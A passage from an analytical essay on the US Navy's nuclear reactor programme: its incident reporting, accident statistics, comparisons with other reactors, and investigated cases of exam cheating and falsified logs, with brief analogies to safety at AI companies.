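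This is plausible for problems that grow. A small leak can become a large one, and a habit of skipping a step can spread through a crew. It is less convincing for rare accidents that have little to do with everyday mistakes, such as one caused by a design error that appears only in unusual conditions. A crew could halve its minor deficiencies without making such an accident any less likely. The reviews of new designs and the accident analyses have to address that risk.

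### What congressional investigators read in 1991

Congress's investigative agency, then called the General Accounting Office, had tested the reporting system before NASA arrived. In 1989, a House subcommittee chairman asked it to investigate allegations about Knolls, including claims that workers had received too much radiation and that reactor designs were unsafe. He was also concerned that Naval Reactors had historically received little outside oversight.

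GAO (1991) describes the methods of the investigators, who worked from January 1990 to February 1991. They sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a safety problem to contact an office in Albany after work or at the weekend. They inspected sites, took their own air samples and had a nuclear engineer study the reactor designs. They also read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 incident reports filed on nine prototype reactors since the reactors began operating.

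The investigators chose the 1,700 reports by category rather than at random. They read every report on certain safety systems, every report of a potential environmental risk, every report written since the start of 1988, and every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had ranked as slightly more significant than the rest. This was a sensible way to look for serious trouble, but it cannot show what the other 10,000 or so reports contained. For 1983 to 1987, it also relied partly on the programme's own ranking.

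Most of the events were minor. In one typical case, a student who was supposed to clean and inspect some fuses removed the wrong ones, and the reactor briefly lost power and shut itself down. The student received more training. In another, a worker entered the reactor space without a pocket radiation meter. His main meter showed no exposure, but the event was reported because he had broken a procedure.

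GAO found that no prototype had ever had an accident that damaged its fuel, and it found no basis for the allegations of unsafe conditions. It also checked a selection of problems found in audits and confirmed that the programme tracked them until they were fixed. The field offices alone had carried out 919 audits in three years.

The investigators did find one serious failure. During three months in 1986, Navy personnel removed asbestos at a Knolls training site in air that exceeded federal exposure limits. The programme's many audits had not prevented this. Naval Reactors sent a five-member board to investigate, which looked beyond the people doing the work and traced the problem to basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled it. The board's recommendations included better engineering controls, training and planning.

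The review covered laboratories and training reactors, not ships. Instructors at the training reactors expect students to make mistakes, so mistakes may be easier to report there than on a submarine whose captain hopes for promotion. The investigators also observed that secrecy had contributed to public mistrust. They found that the programme had classified some documents improperly, but saw no sign that it did so to hide problems.

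### Is it a system of blame?

People working under Rickover's doctrine have real reasons to fear a mistake. A captain has to write personally to a four-star admiral about an incident, and an officer who cannot qualify must leave the programme for good. Because the doctrine also insists on naming the person responsible, it is easy to read as a way of finding someone to punish.

The director learns about most problems because someone reports them, often the person or crew that made the mistake. If each report led to punishment, crews would soon stop reporting blown fuses and forgotten meters. The 12,000 reports from the prototype sites suggest that people there kept writing them. In the cases that GAO described as typical, students who made mistakes were usually given more training.

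The programme also makes it risky to hide a problem. Sites assess themselves before headquarters inspects them, and inspectors criticise a site for any problem its own assessment missed, so a manager is better off reporting and correcting a fault than leaving it for inspectors to find. The heads of field offices and the main contractors also speak privately to the director at least every two weeks, and captains write to him every quarter, or every month while their ships are under maintenance, so it is hard for one manager to keep bad news from him.

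Naval Reactors also supports disagreement. Naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes so that an ensign who is an expert on materials can argue with a captain without either being reminded of rank. Kauffman told the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that Bowman often could not believe it when staff brought him a proposal and said that everyone agreed. A board member asked whether staff still dissented when a ship needed an urgent answer. Kauffman said they did, and that headquarters sometimes took the more cautious course first in those cases and relaxed it after further study.

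Naming the person responsible for a decision tells colleagues whom to question beforehand and whom to ask for an explanation afterwards. Neither requires punishment, so on this evidence blame is a poor description of how the system is meant to work. How well people are protected when they speak up is harder to judge, because nearly all the testimony comes from senior managers. Kauffman also said that most minority opinions differed only slightly from the final decision. That could mean that engineers usually settle their differences early, or that people with larger objections have learned not to press them. Counting the written dissents and tracking their writers' careers would help distinguish these explanations, but the reviewers published no such figures.

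Staff can take a problem straight to the director, but NASA's team noted that the managers in between also learn that someone has reported it. NASA had an anonymous reporting system for people who wanted to avoid this. Some people in the naval programme have instead taken their concerns outside it. GAO (1980) examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at the prototype in Windsor, Connecticut, about matters such as leaking valves, asbestos dust and frequent malfunctions. Nine years later, further allegations about the programme, this time at Knolls, led Congress to send investigators.

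## What the accident statistics can and cannot show

American warships have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident. In *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2026), Brandon Williams calls this record "a direct outgrowth of Rickover's perfectionism". Williams is a former submarine officer who heads the agency that contains the Energy Department's half of Naval Reactors. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) also credits Rickover's philosophy, including personal accountability. Both explanations assume that the Navy has done much better than other operators would have with the same reactors, but the statistics give that assumption only limited support.

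### What the totals count

Miles are a poor measure of reactor safety, because a fast ship covers more of them than a slow one in the same time. A better measure is reactor-years, where one reactor in service for one year adds one reactor-year. According to the Department of Energy, the programme had 97 reactors in operation by December 2024 and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years. The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, which carries Navy text about a retirement in August 2025, gives more than 7,700 reactor-years and 273 reactors since the programme began.

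The last two figures give an average of about 28 years per reactor, close to a submarine's whole service life. The total therefore probably includes long periods when ships were in port with their reactors shut down.

The claim of no accidents also depends on how "accident" is defined. The Black Vault, an archive of government documents, holds a Defense Department definition that appears to date from the mid-1970s. The definition covers an uncontrolled chain reaction that damages the reactor core or releases fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. Read strictly, it would exclude an accident in which the chain reaction stopped and the fuel then melted from its remaining heat. A U.S. Navy instruction on nuclear weapons lists a "radiological accident" separately from a reactor accident, so a spill of radioactive coolant might not be counted.

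Fuel can also fail without anyone outside the ship being harmed. *Life of the Ship Reactors and Accelerated Testing*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes possible failures ranging from leaking fuel to a burst pressure vessel. The main consequence of leaking fuel would be the repair bill, which could be a significant fraction of the price of a submarine. The American government maintains that naval fuel never releases fission products into the coolant, according to the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. No public evidence points to serious fuel damage on an American warship, so zero is a reasonable count even under a broader definition that includes such damage.

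The programme's radiation figures are also good. Mueller, Caskey and Tyson report in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (2026) that monitored workers at its Energy Department sites received an average of 0.005 rem in 2025. The federal limit is 5 rem a year, and nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The total dose at the sites in 2025 was 25.4 rem, higher than in 2024 because staff were taking a prototype out of service.

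*Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a 2025 rate of 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rate for general industry in 2024 was 2.6. No one has died from work at the programme's Energy Department facilities in 40 years. But the programme's figures cover laboratories and training sites, where many people are engineers and scientists, and leave out the shipyards and the fleet. General industry includes factories and warehouses, so some of the gap reflects differences in the kind of work.

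Injury rates are also weak evidence about rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A review panel led by James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for control of its major hazards. Naval Reactors also tracks near misses, and the number reported at the sites in the occupational safety report has fallen for nearly 20 years. The programme attributes the fall to its own vigilance, but the number would also fall if staff had become less willing to report near misses.

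### How much zero accidents can prove

If every reactor has the same small chance, r, of an accident in any given year, the chance of N reactor-years without one is e^(−rN). Statisticians commonly take the highest rate reasonably consistent with an accident-free record to be the value of r that would make such a record only 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives r ≈ 3/N. For 7,600 reactor-years, that is about one accident per 2,500 reactor-years.

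| True accident rate | Accidents expected in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 reactor-years | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 93% |

The accident record almost rules out a rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. It provides little evidence to distinguish one per 10,000 from one per 100,000, a tenfold difference in safety. The upper bound is one per 2,500. The true rate may be far lower, but at the upper bound a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years.

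The NRC uses one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for commercial plants. To show with the same confidence that it met this benchmark, the Navy would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Its present fleet would take another 230 years to reach that total.

An AI company would have much less data. If it completed 100 training runs without a serious accident, the same arithmetic would rule out only accident rates above about 3 per cent per run.

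The calculation also wrongly treats every reactor-year as equally informative. The first Virginia-class submarine entered service in 2004 with a reactor core meant to last 33 years, so no core in that class has reached the end of its planned life. If the cores share a fault that appears only after 30 years, thousands of reactor-years on older designs would not reveal it. Naval Reactors has to look for such faults by other means. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told senators that its engineers examine used cores and compare them with design predictions.

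### The comparison with commercial reactors

American commercial reactors have accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years. Their best-known accident happened in March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, cooling water escaped and about half of one reactor's core melted. If that single accident gives the true commercial rate, one per 5,000 reactor-years, then at the same rate the expected number of Navy accidents by now would be 1.5, and the chance of none would still be 22 per cent.

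This overstates how precisely one accident can establish the commercial rate, which could easily be several times higher or lower. A fairer test assumes that both fleets share an unknown rate and that exactly one accident occurred between them. The chance that it would happen in the commercial fleet is then 5,000 divided by 12,600, or about 40 per cent. Those odds are close to even, so the accident record alone cannot prove that the naval regime is superior.

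The answer depends on what counts as a commercial accident. In 1966 some fuel melted in Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled demonstration reactor near Detroit. Including Fermi 1 lowers the chance that both accidents would be commercial to about 16 per cent. But commercial plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident, under a different system of training and ownership.

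A naval reactor also produces much less energy in a year than a commercial one. According to the fact sheet from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the largest naval reactors have less than a fifth of the power rating of a large commercial plant, and those on aircraft carriers average less than 15 per cent of full power over the life of the ship. Commercial reactors normally run near full power, so a carrier's reactor produces less than about 3 per cent as much energy per year as a large commercial one. If the risk of an accident rose in proportion to energy, and all naval reactors ran like those on carriers, the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years would be equivalent to fewer than 230 commercial ones.

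That adjustment is probably too harsh, because naval crews start, stop and change the power of their reactors much more often than commercial operators do, and each change is a chance to make a mistake. But the adjustment shows how much the comparison depends on the unit used.

### SL-1 and the Soviet submarines

The Navy compares more favourably with other military programmes. The US Army ran a handful of small reactors, and on 3 January 1961 one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded and killed its three operators. They were reconnecting the control rods, which absorb neutrons and hold down the chain reaction. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches, but one of the men lifted it about twenty. Power rose to thousands of times its normal level within a few thousandths of a second. According to *Criticality Accidents*, the Atomic Energy Commission's operations had 26 unplanned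 surges of this general kind in 28 years, and SL-1 alone caused 98 per cent of the property damage.

The Army's reactors ran for fewer than 100 reactor-years. If they had been as safe per year as the Navy's, the chance of the two programmes' only accident being the Army's would have been just over 1 per cent. People compare the Navy with the Army partly because the Army's SL-1 reactor exploded, which exaggerates the contrast, but luck alone is still a poor explanation for the difference between their records.

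The mistake at SL-1 was fatal because the reactor's design allowed the withdrawal of one rod to start a runaway chain reaction. Naval Reactors had its trainee engineers design cores that would be safe even with one rod stuck outside, and a core of that kind would have stayed safe despite the operator's error. Two of the three men at SL-1 were already qualified operators. The accident is therefore better evidence for qualifying the engineers who design and approve a system than for qualifying only the people who run it.

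Soviet submarines did the same work as American ones, and several had severe reactor accidents. In July 1961 a pipe failed in the cooling system of K-19. The reactor had no backup cooling, so crew members improvised one inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1968 fuel overheated in K-27, whose reactor used liquid metal as its coolant, and nine men died. In 1985 workers refuelling K-431 near Vladivostok raised the control rods along with the reactor lid. This started a chain reaction, and the resulting explosion killed ten people.

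If the American and Soviet fleets had run for the same number of reactor-years at the same level of risk, there would be a one in eight chance that all three of these accidents were Soviet. Soviet submarines had other reactor accidents, and including each one halves that chance. The accidents make it hard to argue that naval reactors are safe regardless of who builds and runs them.

The Soviet submarine accidents are less helpful in showing what made American naval reactors safe. K-19 lacked a basic safety system. K-27 used a type of coolant that Rickover had tried in the submarine Seawolf and then abandoned in favour of pressurised water. K-431 comes closest to a test of qualification and supervision, since the way people carried out a shipyard job caused its reactor to explode.

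### Thresher and Scorpion

The US Navy has lost two nuclear-powered submarines. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) records that Thresher sank on 10 April 1963, 200 miles southeast of Maine, and Scorpion on 22 May 1968, 400 miles southwest of the Azores. The sinking of Thresher killed 129 people, and that of Scorpion killed 99.

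Survey teams returned to both wrecks several times, most recently in 1998, to sample the water, sediment and marine life. They found no sign that either reactor's fuel had released radioactivity. The sediment contained low levels of cobalt-60 from the coolant systems, but the highest reading in 1998 was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. Neither sinking was a reactor accident by the programme's definition.

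Thresher's reactor may still have contributed to its loss. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe had probably failed and that the flooding had caused an electrical fault, which shut the reactor down. Without propulsion, the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and it failed to empty its ballast tanks quickly enough to float up. Some later analysts doubt that flooding came first but agree that the reactor shut down. After the loss, Naval Reactors gave crews a faster way to restart a reactor. An automatic shutdown protects the core, but a submarine in trouble at depth also needs power, and a count of reactor accidents records only whether the core survived. Investigators never established why Scorpion sank.

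### Other explanations for the record

Reactor design is probably the strongest alternative to Rickover's personnel system as an explanation for the Navy's safety record. A naval reactor tends to correct itself, because its power falls when the cooling water overheats and rises when the water turns colder. The fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown, and this heat melted the core at Three Mile Island. Naval reactors can remove it without electric pumps by natural convection, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks to replace it. They also produce less of it, because they are small and usually run at low power. As a last resort, the crew can bring in seawater for cooling.

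The fuel is solid metal and can withstand shocks of more than 50 times the force of gravity, because the Navy expects its ships to be hit in battle. A welded cooling system, a reinforced compartment and the hull surround the fuel. According to the fact sheet, the NRC and its advisory committee found that military requirements had made some features more demanding than a commercial plant needs.

In GAO's case of the student who pulled out the wrong fuses, safe design made up for a failure of training.

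But people inside the programme chose these designs, and the director and his engineers were accountable for them. Good design therefore weakens the case that operator training explains the accident record, but does much less to weaken the case for the rules governing engineers at headquarters. This matters for AI companies because a training run has no physical feedback that weakens the effect of a faulty grader, so the engineer who approves the grader has less protection from a mistake than a sailor at a reactor panel.

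The programme's position as both developer and customer may also have helped. It builds reactors for one user, the Navy, whose fleet has only seven classes of nuclear-powered warship, so a lesson from one ship often applies directly to dozens of others. No utility loses money on electricity sales while engineers investigate a fault. Funding has also been fairly dependable, which gives engineers time to test a design but doesn't ensure that they choose a cautious one. Houston thanked Congress for its "historically strong support" and described more than two decades of government-funded work on the reactor for the new Columbia-class submarines. However, he was asking for a budget at the time, and he also told senators that many key buildings dated from the late 1940s and needed replacing.

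Secrecy could make the record look better than it is. The programme's staff write its annual safety reports and its director approves them, but outsiders have checked some of the results. The Environmental Protection Agency has surveyed American harbours, and Japan has taken its own samples in ports that American nuclear-powered warships had visited more than 1,200 times by the date of the fact sheet. Neither found harm to the environment. A large release near shore would have been very hard to hide from them. Damaged fuel that stayed inside a submarine's cooling system would be easier to conceal, although the crew would know about it and the Navy would have to explain an expensive repair. Secrecy is therefore more likely to have hidden near misses than disasters.

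The personnel system plausibly made a difference too, but without a comparable fleet under laxer rules, the accident totals cannot measure how much.

### Two theories of accidents in complex systems

Researchers who study dangerous technologies disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. Their work became the basis of high-reliability theory, which holds that some organisations can run hazardous systems with very few serious failures by training constantly, keeping backup systems, watching closely for small errors, and letting people near a problem take charge when time is short.

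In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. He also thought that managers could not meet the demands of such systems, because tight coupling requires central control and prompt obedience, while complexity requires people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise.

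Naval Reactors tries to meet both demands by having headquarters control changes to the plant and teaching sailors enough physics to handle an unfamiliar fault during radio silence. High-reliability theorists would expect this combination to keep working as long as the Navy maintains its training and its readiness to report errors. They would expect a decline in those habits to be the first sign of trouble.

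Perrow's theory also allows for a clean record. He called accidents normal because they follow from a system's structure, not because they are frequent, and he gave no accident rate that could be tested against the Navy's 7,600 reactor-years. A small reactor that cools itself by convection is less tightly coupled than a large commercial one, because the crew has more time to correct a mistake. In his theory, the Navy's success could be due more to simpler machinery than to better people.

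Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and close calls with American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, but in military archives Sagan found many dangerous near misses, including several during the Cuban missile crisis. He also found officials who had explained them away or failed to learn from them. He especially doubted that strict military discipline always improves safety, because loyalty to a unit can lead its members to hide mistakes from outsiders.

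Sagan's history is a warning against choosing an organisation for its clean record and then assuming that its practices produced that record. If his account applies to Naval Reactors, the programme could go decades without an accident while crews copied examination answers or signed for checks they had not made. Evidence of this misconduct would be in personnel files and investigations.

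## Attrition, workload and cheating in personnel data and investigations

Among recruits who joined the Navy for nuclear training between 2010 and 2014 and finished boot camp, about three in ten never reached the fleet as nuclear operators. Krahn's estimate of a tenth covers only students who failed academically. The larger figure also includes sailors who fell ill, broke the rules or moved to another job for any reason.

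That figure comes from *Gender Differences in Post-Bootcamp, Pre-Fleet Losses* (Geraghty, Parcell and colleagues, 2018), which used personnel records to follow about 55,000 recruits whom the Navy had promised nuclear jobs between 1995 and 2014. The data cover only enlisted sailors and do not separate losses at Nuclear Power School from losses at the prototypes.

| Recruits promised a nuclear job | Left during boot camp | Left the Navy during later training | Reached the fleet in another job | Reached the fleet in a nuclear job |
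|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, 1995–1999 | 9% | 13% | 26% | 48% |
| Men, 2010–2014 | 7% | 9% | 18% | 65% |
| Women, 1995–1999 | 11% | 27% | 21% | 36% |
| Women, 2010–2014 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 56% |

The published percentages do not quite add up to 100, but they still show a large improvement. Better recruits cannot easily explain it, because the men's average entrance score rose only from 89 to 91. The schools may have taught better or given struggling students more help. They may also have become more lenient, which attrition figures alone cannot rule out.

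Women's scores were almost identical to men's, yet women who had finished boot camp were about twice as likely as men to leave the Navy before reaching a ship. The Navy more often recorded health or family reasons for women's departures, and drugs, alcohol or other misconduct for men's. The training therefore loses some people for reasons that have little to do with whether they could learn to run a reactor.

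Attrition also cannot show that the people who remain are better operators. In a thesis on Naval Academy graduates, Polk (2003) defined a technically competent submarine officer as one who had completed Nuclear Power School, prototype training and the engineer officer's examination. Officers who completed all three were therefore competent by definition. A test of whether the examinations identify better operators would compare the results with something outside the schools, such as how well officers later handled faults at sea.

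### Training time, bonuses and budgets

An enlisted nuclear sailor owes the Navy six years and takes about 26 months to reach a first ship. A sailor who leaves when the contract ends has spent more than a third of those six years in training. Among those who finished boot camp, only 64 per cent of the men and 44 per cent of the women were still in the Navy six years after enlisting. Some of these sailors had moved to other work, so the share still in nuclear jobs was lower.

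Many of those who remain leave once they are free to. About 27 per cent of nuclear-trained men would stay through their seventh year of service at the yearly retention rates of 2008 to 2012, which Geraghty and colleagues reproduce from earlier research on surface-ship jobs. The figure was 39 per cent for electronics technicians but only 17 per cent for ordinary machinist's mates, who run conventional engine rooms, so reactor work may not be the only reason people leave.

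The Navy pays bonuses to keep the sailors who maintain its reactors. In 2009, 15 of the roughly 350 such sailors on the aircraft carrier George Washington re-enlisted for another four or five years and received about $90,000 each, according to *Attrition* (2009), from the military news site StrategyPage. One ship's bonuses in one year are a poor guide to what the Navy pays now.

It is less clear that larger bonuses would keep more officers. *Nuclear Officer Bonus & Incentive Pay (NOBIP) and Retention* covers 2,058 nuclear officers in seven year groups. Officers were more likely to stay if they were married or had dependants, and when unemployment was high. The researchers recommended that the Navy study reasons for leaving other than money before raising the bonus. The unemployment finding suggests that the Navy is competing with civilian employers for people it has trained at public expense.

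Supervision is a small part of the programme's budget. Congress gave the Energy Department's half of Naval Reactors about $1.9 billion for 2024. Roughly $60 million of that was for the federal staff who direct the work from headquarters and the field offices, and most of the rest went on laboratories, reactor development and buildings. The Navy pays its own officers and sailors separately, so neither sum is the full cost of training an operator.

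The budget also does not show how much of the director's time the system takes. Houston told senators in May 2025 that he had interviewed hundreds of officer candidates in his first year. He also said that his civilian and contract staff were in high demand elsewhere, and that many stayed because the work supported national defence.

### Hours and health

Students at Nuclear Power School typically spend 40 to 45 hours a week in the classroom, according to Naval Nuclear Power Training Command's *Nuclear Power School*. Evidence about qualified operators' hours is mostly anecdotal. StrategyPage reports that carrier and submarine crews tend to regard the nuclear sailors as the hardest-working people on board, and that much of those sailors' work is paperwork.

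Health research usually covers whole crews. Brower (2025), in a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied ships in long overhauls, including the years-long refuelling of aircraft carriers. The thesis links harsh industrial conditions, heavy workloads and staff shortages to a higher risk of suicide and substance abuse. Reactor department sailors are a minority of a carrier's crew, so this work cannot show whether they fare worse than their shipmates. Researchers would have to compare the sleep, working hours and medical records of nuclear and non-nuclear sailors on the same ships to find out.

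Workload comes up more often in investigations of dishonesty, where people had a reason to explain themselves.

### False chemistry records on the Hampton

The water that cools a naval reactor has to be very pure because the wrong chemistry can corrode metal, so sailors test it regularly and log the results. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton had skipped daily checks for more than a month and filled in the logs as if they had done them. The Herald's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* reports that other members of the submarine's squadron discovered this in a routine examination near the end of a Pacific deployment. The Navy first punished six people and then relieved the captain, Commander Michael Portland, as Carter reported in *Sub commander dismissed; false records found*.

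The Navy's fuller report, released the following March, described a longer deception in which crew members had falsified weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006, according to Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating*. By then the Navy had disciplined 11 people and dismissed the chief engineer as well as the captain. Inspectors found no damage to the reactor core.

Investigators also learned of cheating on the examinations that certified officers. One officer alleged that he and others had falsified scores or received answers in advance. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer officer, quotes the press account of these findings. Rear Admiral Joe Walsh, who commanded the Pacific submarine force, wrote that Portland "set unachievable standards for his crew, was intolerant of failure" and berated people in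 public. Walsh also faulted Portland for missing the problems for more than a year.

The blogger thought some of the charges were excessive. He wrote that it is almost impossible on a submarine to give senior people a requalification examination they have not helped prepare or review. An AI company would have the same difficulty if the few dozen engineers who understood its training system examined one another.

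### Answer keys on the Memphis

In November 2010 the Navy learned that a junior officer on the submarine USS Memphis had an answer key in his email. It relieved the captain, Commander Charles Maher, on 18 November, while investigating ten of his crew, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010). The Navy held Maher responsible for declining standards of integrity on the ship, though nobody accused him of taking part in the cheating.

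The Associated Press obtained the investigation report, and its account appears in Fox News' *AP Enterprise*. Sailors had received answers by email before qualification exams, taken tests with no supervisor present and openly asked officers for the answer keys. One said test takers were encouraged to "use their time wisely" during breaks, which he took as a hint to look up answers. The Navy punished 13 people, and only three of them returned for the submarine's final deployment. The account gives no start date for the cheating.

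Some of the mechanical operators had cheated partly because the examination was badly designed and its questions did not match the expected answers. After the crew corrected these faults, five of eight sailors stopped using the answer keys. The group is very small, but this is the closest that any of these cases comes to an experiment, and it suggests that a better examination can reduce cheating without harsher punishment. The investigators proposed supervising every qualification examination. The Navy encouraged commanders to make any changes they thought necessary.

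Former officers said the cheating on the Memphis was an extreme example of a common practice. Christopher Brownfield, who had served on USS Hartford, wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *The culture problem surfaces from the deep* (2010) that a respected colleague there told him none of the other officers had passed the basic qualification examination honestly. The colleague called it "just an administrative check-off". Brownfield passed on his fifth attempt, but later learned that senior crew members had falsified his scores to avoid attention from headquarters. As an instructor in 2005, he heard similar stories from about a dozen other crews.

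Naval Reactors disagreed. Its spokesman, Thomas Dougan, said 16,000 nuclear-trained people took several examinations a year, and on average only one or two cheating cases a year led the Navy to remove someone's nuclear qualifications. The Atlantic submarine force's inspector general later investigated a Memphis crew member's complaint that cheating was pervasive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* reports that the force's commander declared the claim unsubstantiated. Brownfield said no investigator had contacted him.

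Admiral Kirkland Donald, then director of Naval Reactors, had been less sure. In September 2010, two months before the Memphis case broke, he wrote to the head of the Navy about Brownfield's allegations. He said he wished he could report that the problem was solved, but "we still have occasional events that indicate that we haven't".

### The Pencil Files at Charleston

Staff at the Navy's reactor school had been cheating for about four years when Dougan gave his figures. Experienced sailors who return from the fleet to teach at the Charleston training unit must requalify before they can operate its reactors. Sometime before 2007, someone took the written tests and answers for one supervisory watchstation from a Navy computer.

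*Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) describes how staff shared the "Pencil Files", which contained all 600 answers to five versions of the test. They passed the files on by personal email, compact disc and thumb drive. Someone gave the candidate a "Pencil Number" to show which version to expect. The school used the versions in a predictable order and had hardly changed the questions since 2004, although its rules required frequent changes.

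The cheating had lasted at least seven years when a sailor reported it in early February 2014. Admiral John Richardson, who had succeeded Donald, told reporters the next day that the sailor had been asked to join in and had recognised that this was wrong (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing with Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Greenert*, 2014). But investigators later said that news reports about cheating by Air Force missile officers in Montana had made the sailor more afraid of being caught, and that this fear outweighed the pressure from his peers. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that he had hesitated because he thought the cheating was so widespread. Seven others who knew about the scheme said they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions.

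*Navy Probes Cheating Allegations at Nuke Reactor School* (Garamone, 2014) reports that the Navy initially investigated about 30 of the 150 watchstanders. After more than 950 interviews, it had implicated 78 sailors. Richardson met each of them. He cleared 32 and removed 34 from the programme, and the Navy began discharging those 34. He suspended the punishment of two who had played a minor part. The other ten, whom he regarded as the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation in August.

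The reactors were already shut down for maintenance when the cheating was discovered, and Richardson refused to let them restart until he was personally satisfied with the corrections. The school tightened control over its examinations, and he promised more ethics training. He also acted to reduce the pressure on the roughly 300 instructors, because many of the accused had said the workplace was stressful.

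Officers fared better than the enlisted staff. Courthouse News quotes a statement in which Richardson promised to hold officials accountable for letting the cheating continue undetected. He gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the examinations. The executive officer who approved the tests had not known about the cheating and was not punished. Dougan pointed out that the executive officer had held the job for only a small part of the seven years.

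That excuse is fair to him, but it shows a weakness in personal accountability. When officers change jobs every few years, each can say that a long-running failure began under someone else. Richardson, too, had been director for little more than a year. He told reporters that he took full responsibility, and in 2015 he became the Navy's most senior officer.

### Two other cases

Two junior sailors at the school that prepares recruits for Nuclear Power School falsified their fitness test scores on their first day. They told investigators they had learned to do this at boot camp, according to Navy Times' *RDCs pushed recruits to cheat on boot camp PT* (2015). Their case suggests that some recruits learn to falsify records before they enter the nuclear programme.

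The submarine Scranton is a closer parallel to the Hampton. Navy Times found in *The worst command inside the submarine Scranton's dysfunction* (2022) that some of the crew cut corners during a long Pacific deployment and kept problems from the captain because they feared his anger. The Navy fired him. Fifteen years after the Hampton, a crew was again hiding problems from a captain they feared, despite the programme's channels for reporting bad news to senior leaders.

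### Empty ritual or working safeguard?

Brownfield attributes the cheating to examinations that stopped matching what operators did every day. In this account, headquarters and commanders kept raising the standard on paper, and busy people came to see an answer key as a way through the paperwork. That explanation fits the sailors on the Memphis who gave up cheating once the test made sense, and a school that left its questions almost unchanged for ten years.

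John Fischer, a former officer who had helped oversee examinations, told the Associated Press that the tests were meant to be hard and that a certain number of failures helped crews find weaknesses. This works only if crews can report failures without being penalized. Low scores could hurt a ship's rating and lead to a sailor losing his place on board, so crews and individual sailors both had a reason to avoid an honest result.

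The Navy has a better record of removing cheats than of detecting them. It dismissed the captain of the Memphis within two weeks and expelled 34 people from Charleston, where many employers would have settled for warnings. But a routine examination caught the Hampton's false logs only after many months, and the cheating on its officers' tests came out in the wider investigation that followed. At Charleston, a review of how the programme examined and trained people had been running for about four months when the sailor came forward, prompted partly by the news from Montana. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon cheating scandals* quotes Martin Cook, a professor of military ethics at the Naval War College, who objected that such a system relies on "the one rare individual" who sees that something is wrong.

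Dougan's one or two cases a year therefore count only the cheating the Navy had caught, and they leave out the group at Charleston, which nobody had yet discovered.

Richardson argued that the reactors had been safe throughout because the written test was one of several checks. Candidates also faced a three-person oral board and a practical test on the plant, and inspectors watched them at work afterwards. None of these had raised major concerns. The instructors had also qualified twice before, as students and again at sea. This is reasonable evidence that they could run a reactor. But either they already knew the material and the written test added little, or they did not know it and the oral boards and inspectors had missed the gap.

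A supervised exam with new questions for the people who had cheated would have helped settle which it was, but the retesting Richardson announced was for staff who were not under suspicion.

The Navy could run a broader test by giving a random sample of crews an unannounced examination written elsewhere and comparing the scores with their usual ones. A large drop would suggest that cheating or coaching was common. The Navy could then check whether the new scores predicted how the same people performed in drills and how often their mistakes led to event reports. If they did not, Brownfield would be right about the examinations, regardless of how many cheats the Navy caught. Comparing crews' working hours would help to show whether overwork was causing the cheating. If it was, adding staff might reduce cheating more than tighter control of the answer keys would.

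## Comparisons with civil nuclear plants, NASA and the surface Navy

The four men on duty when the accident at Three Mile Island began had all learned reactor work in the Navy. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several pieces of equipment failed, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor started to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut the flow because a gauge reading led them to think the system held too much water. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left the pumps running.

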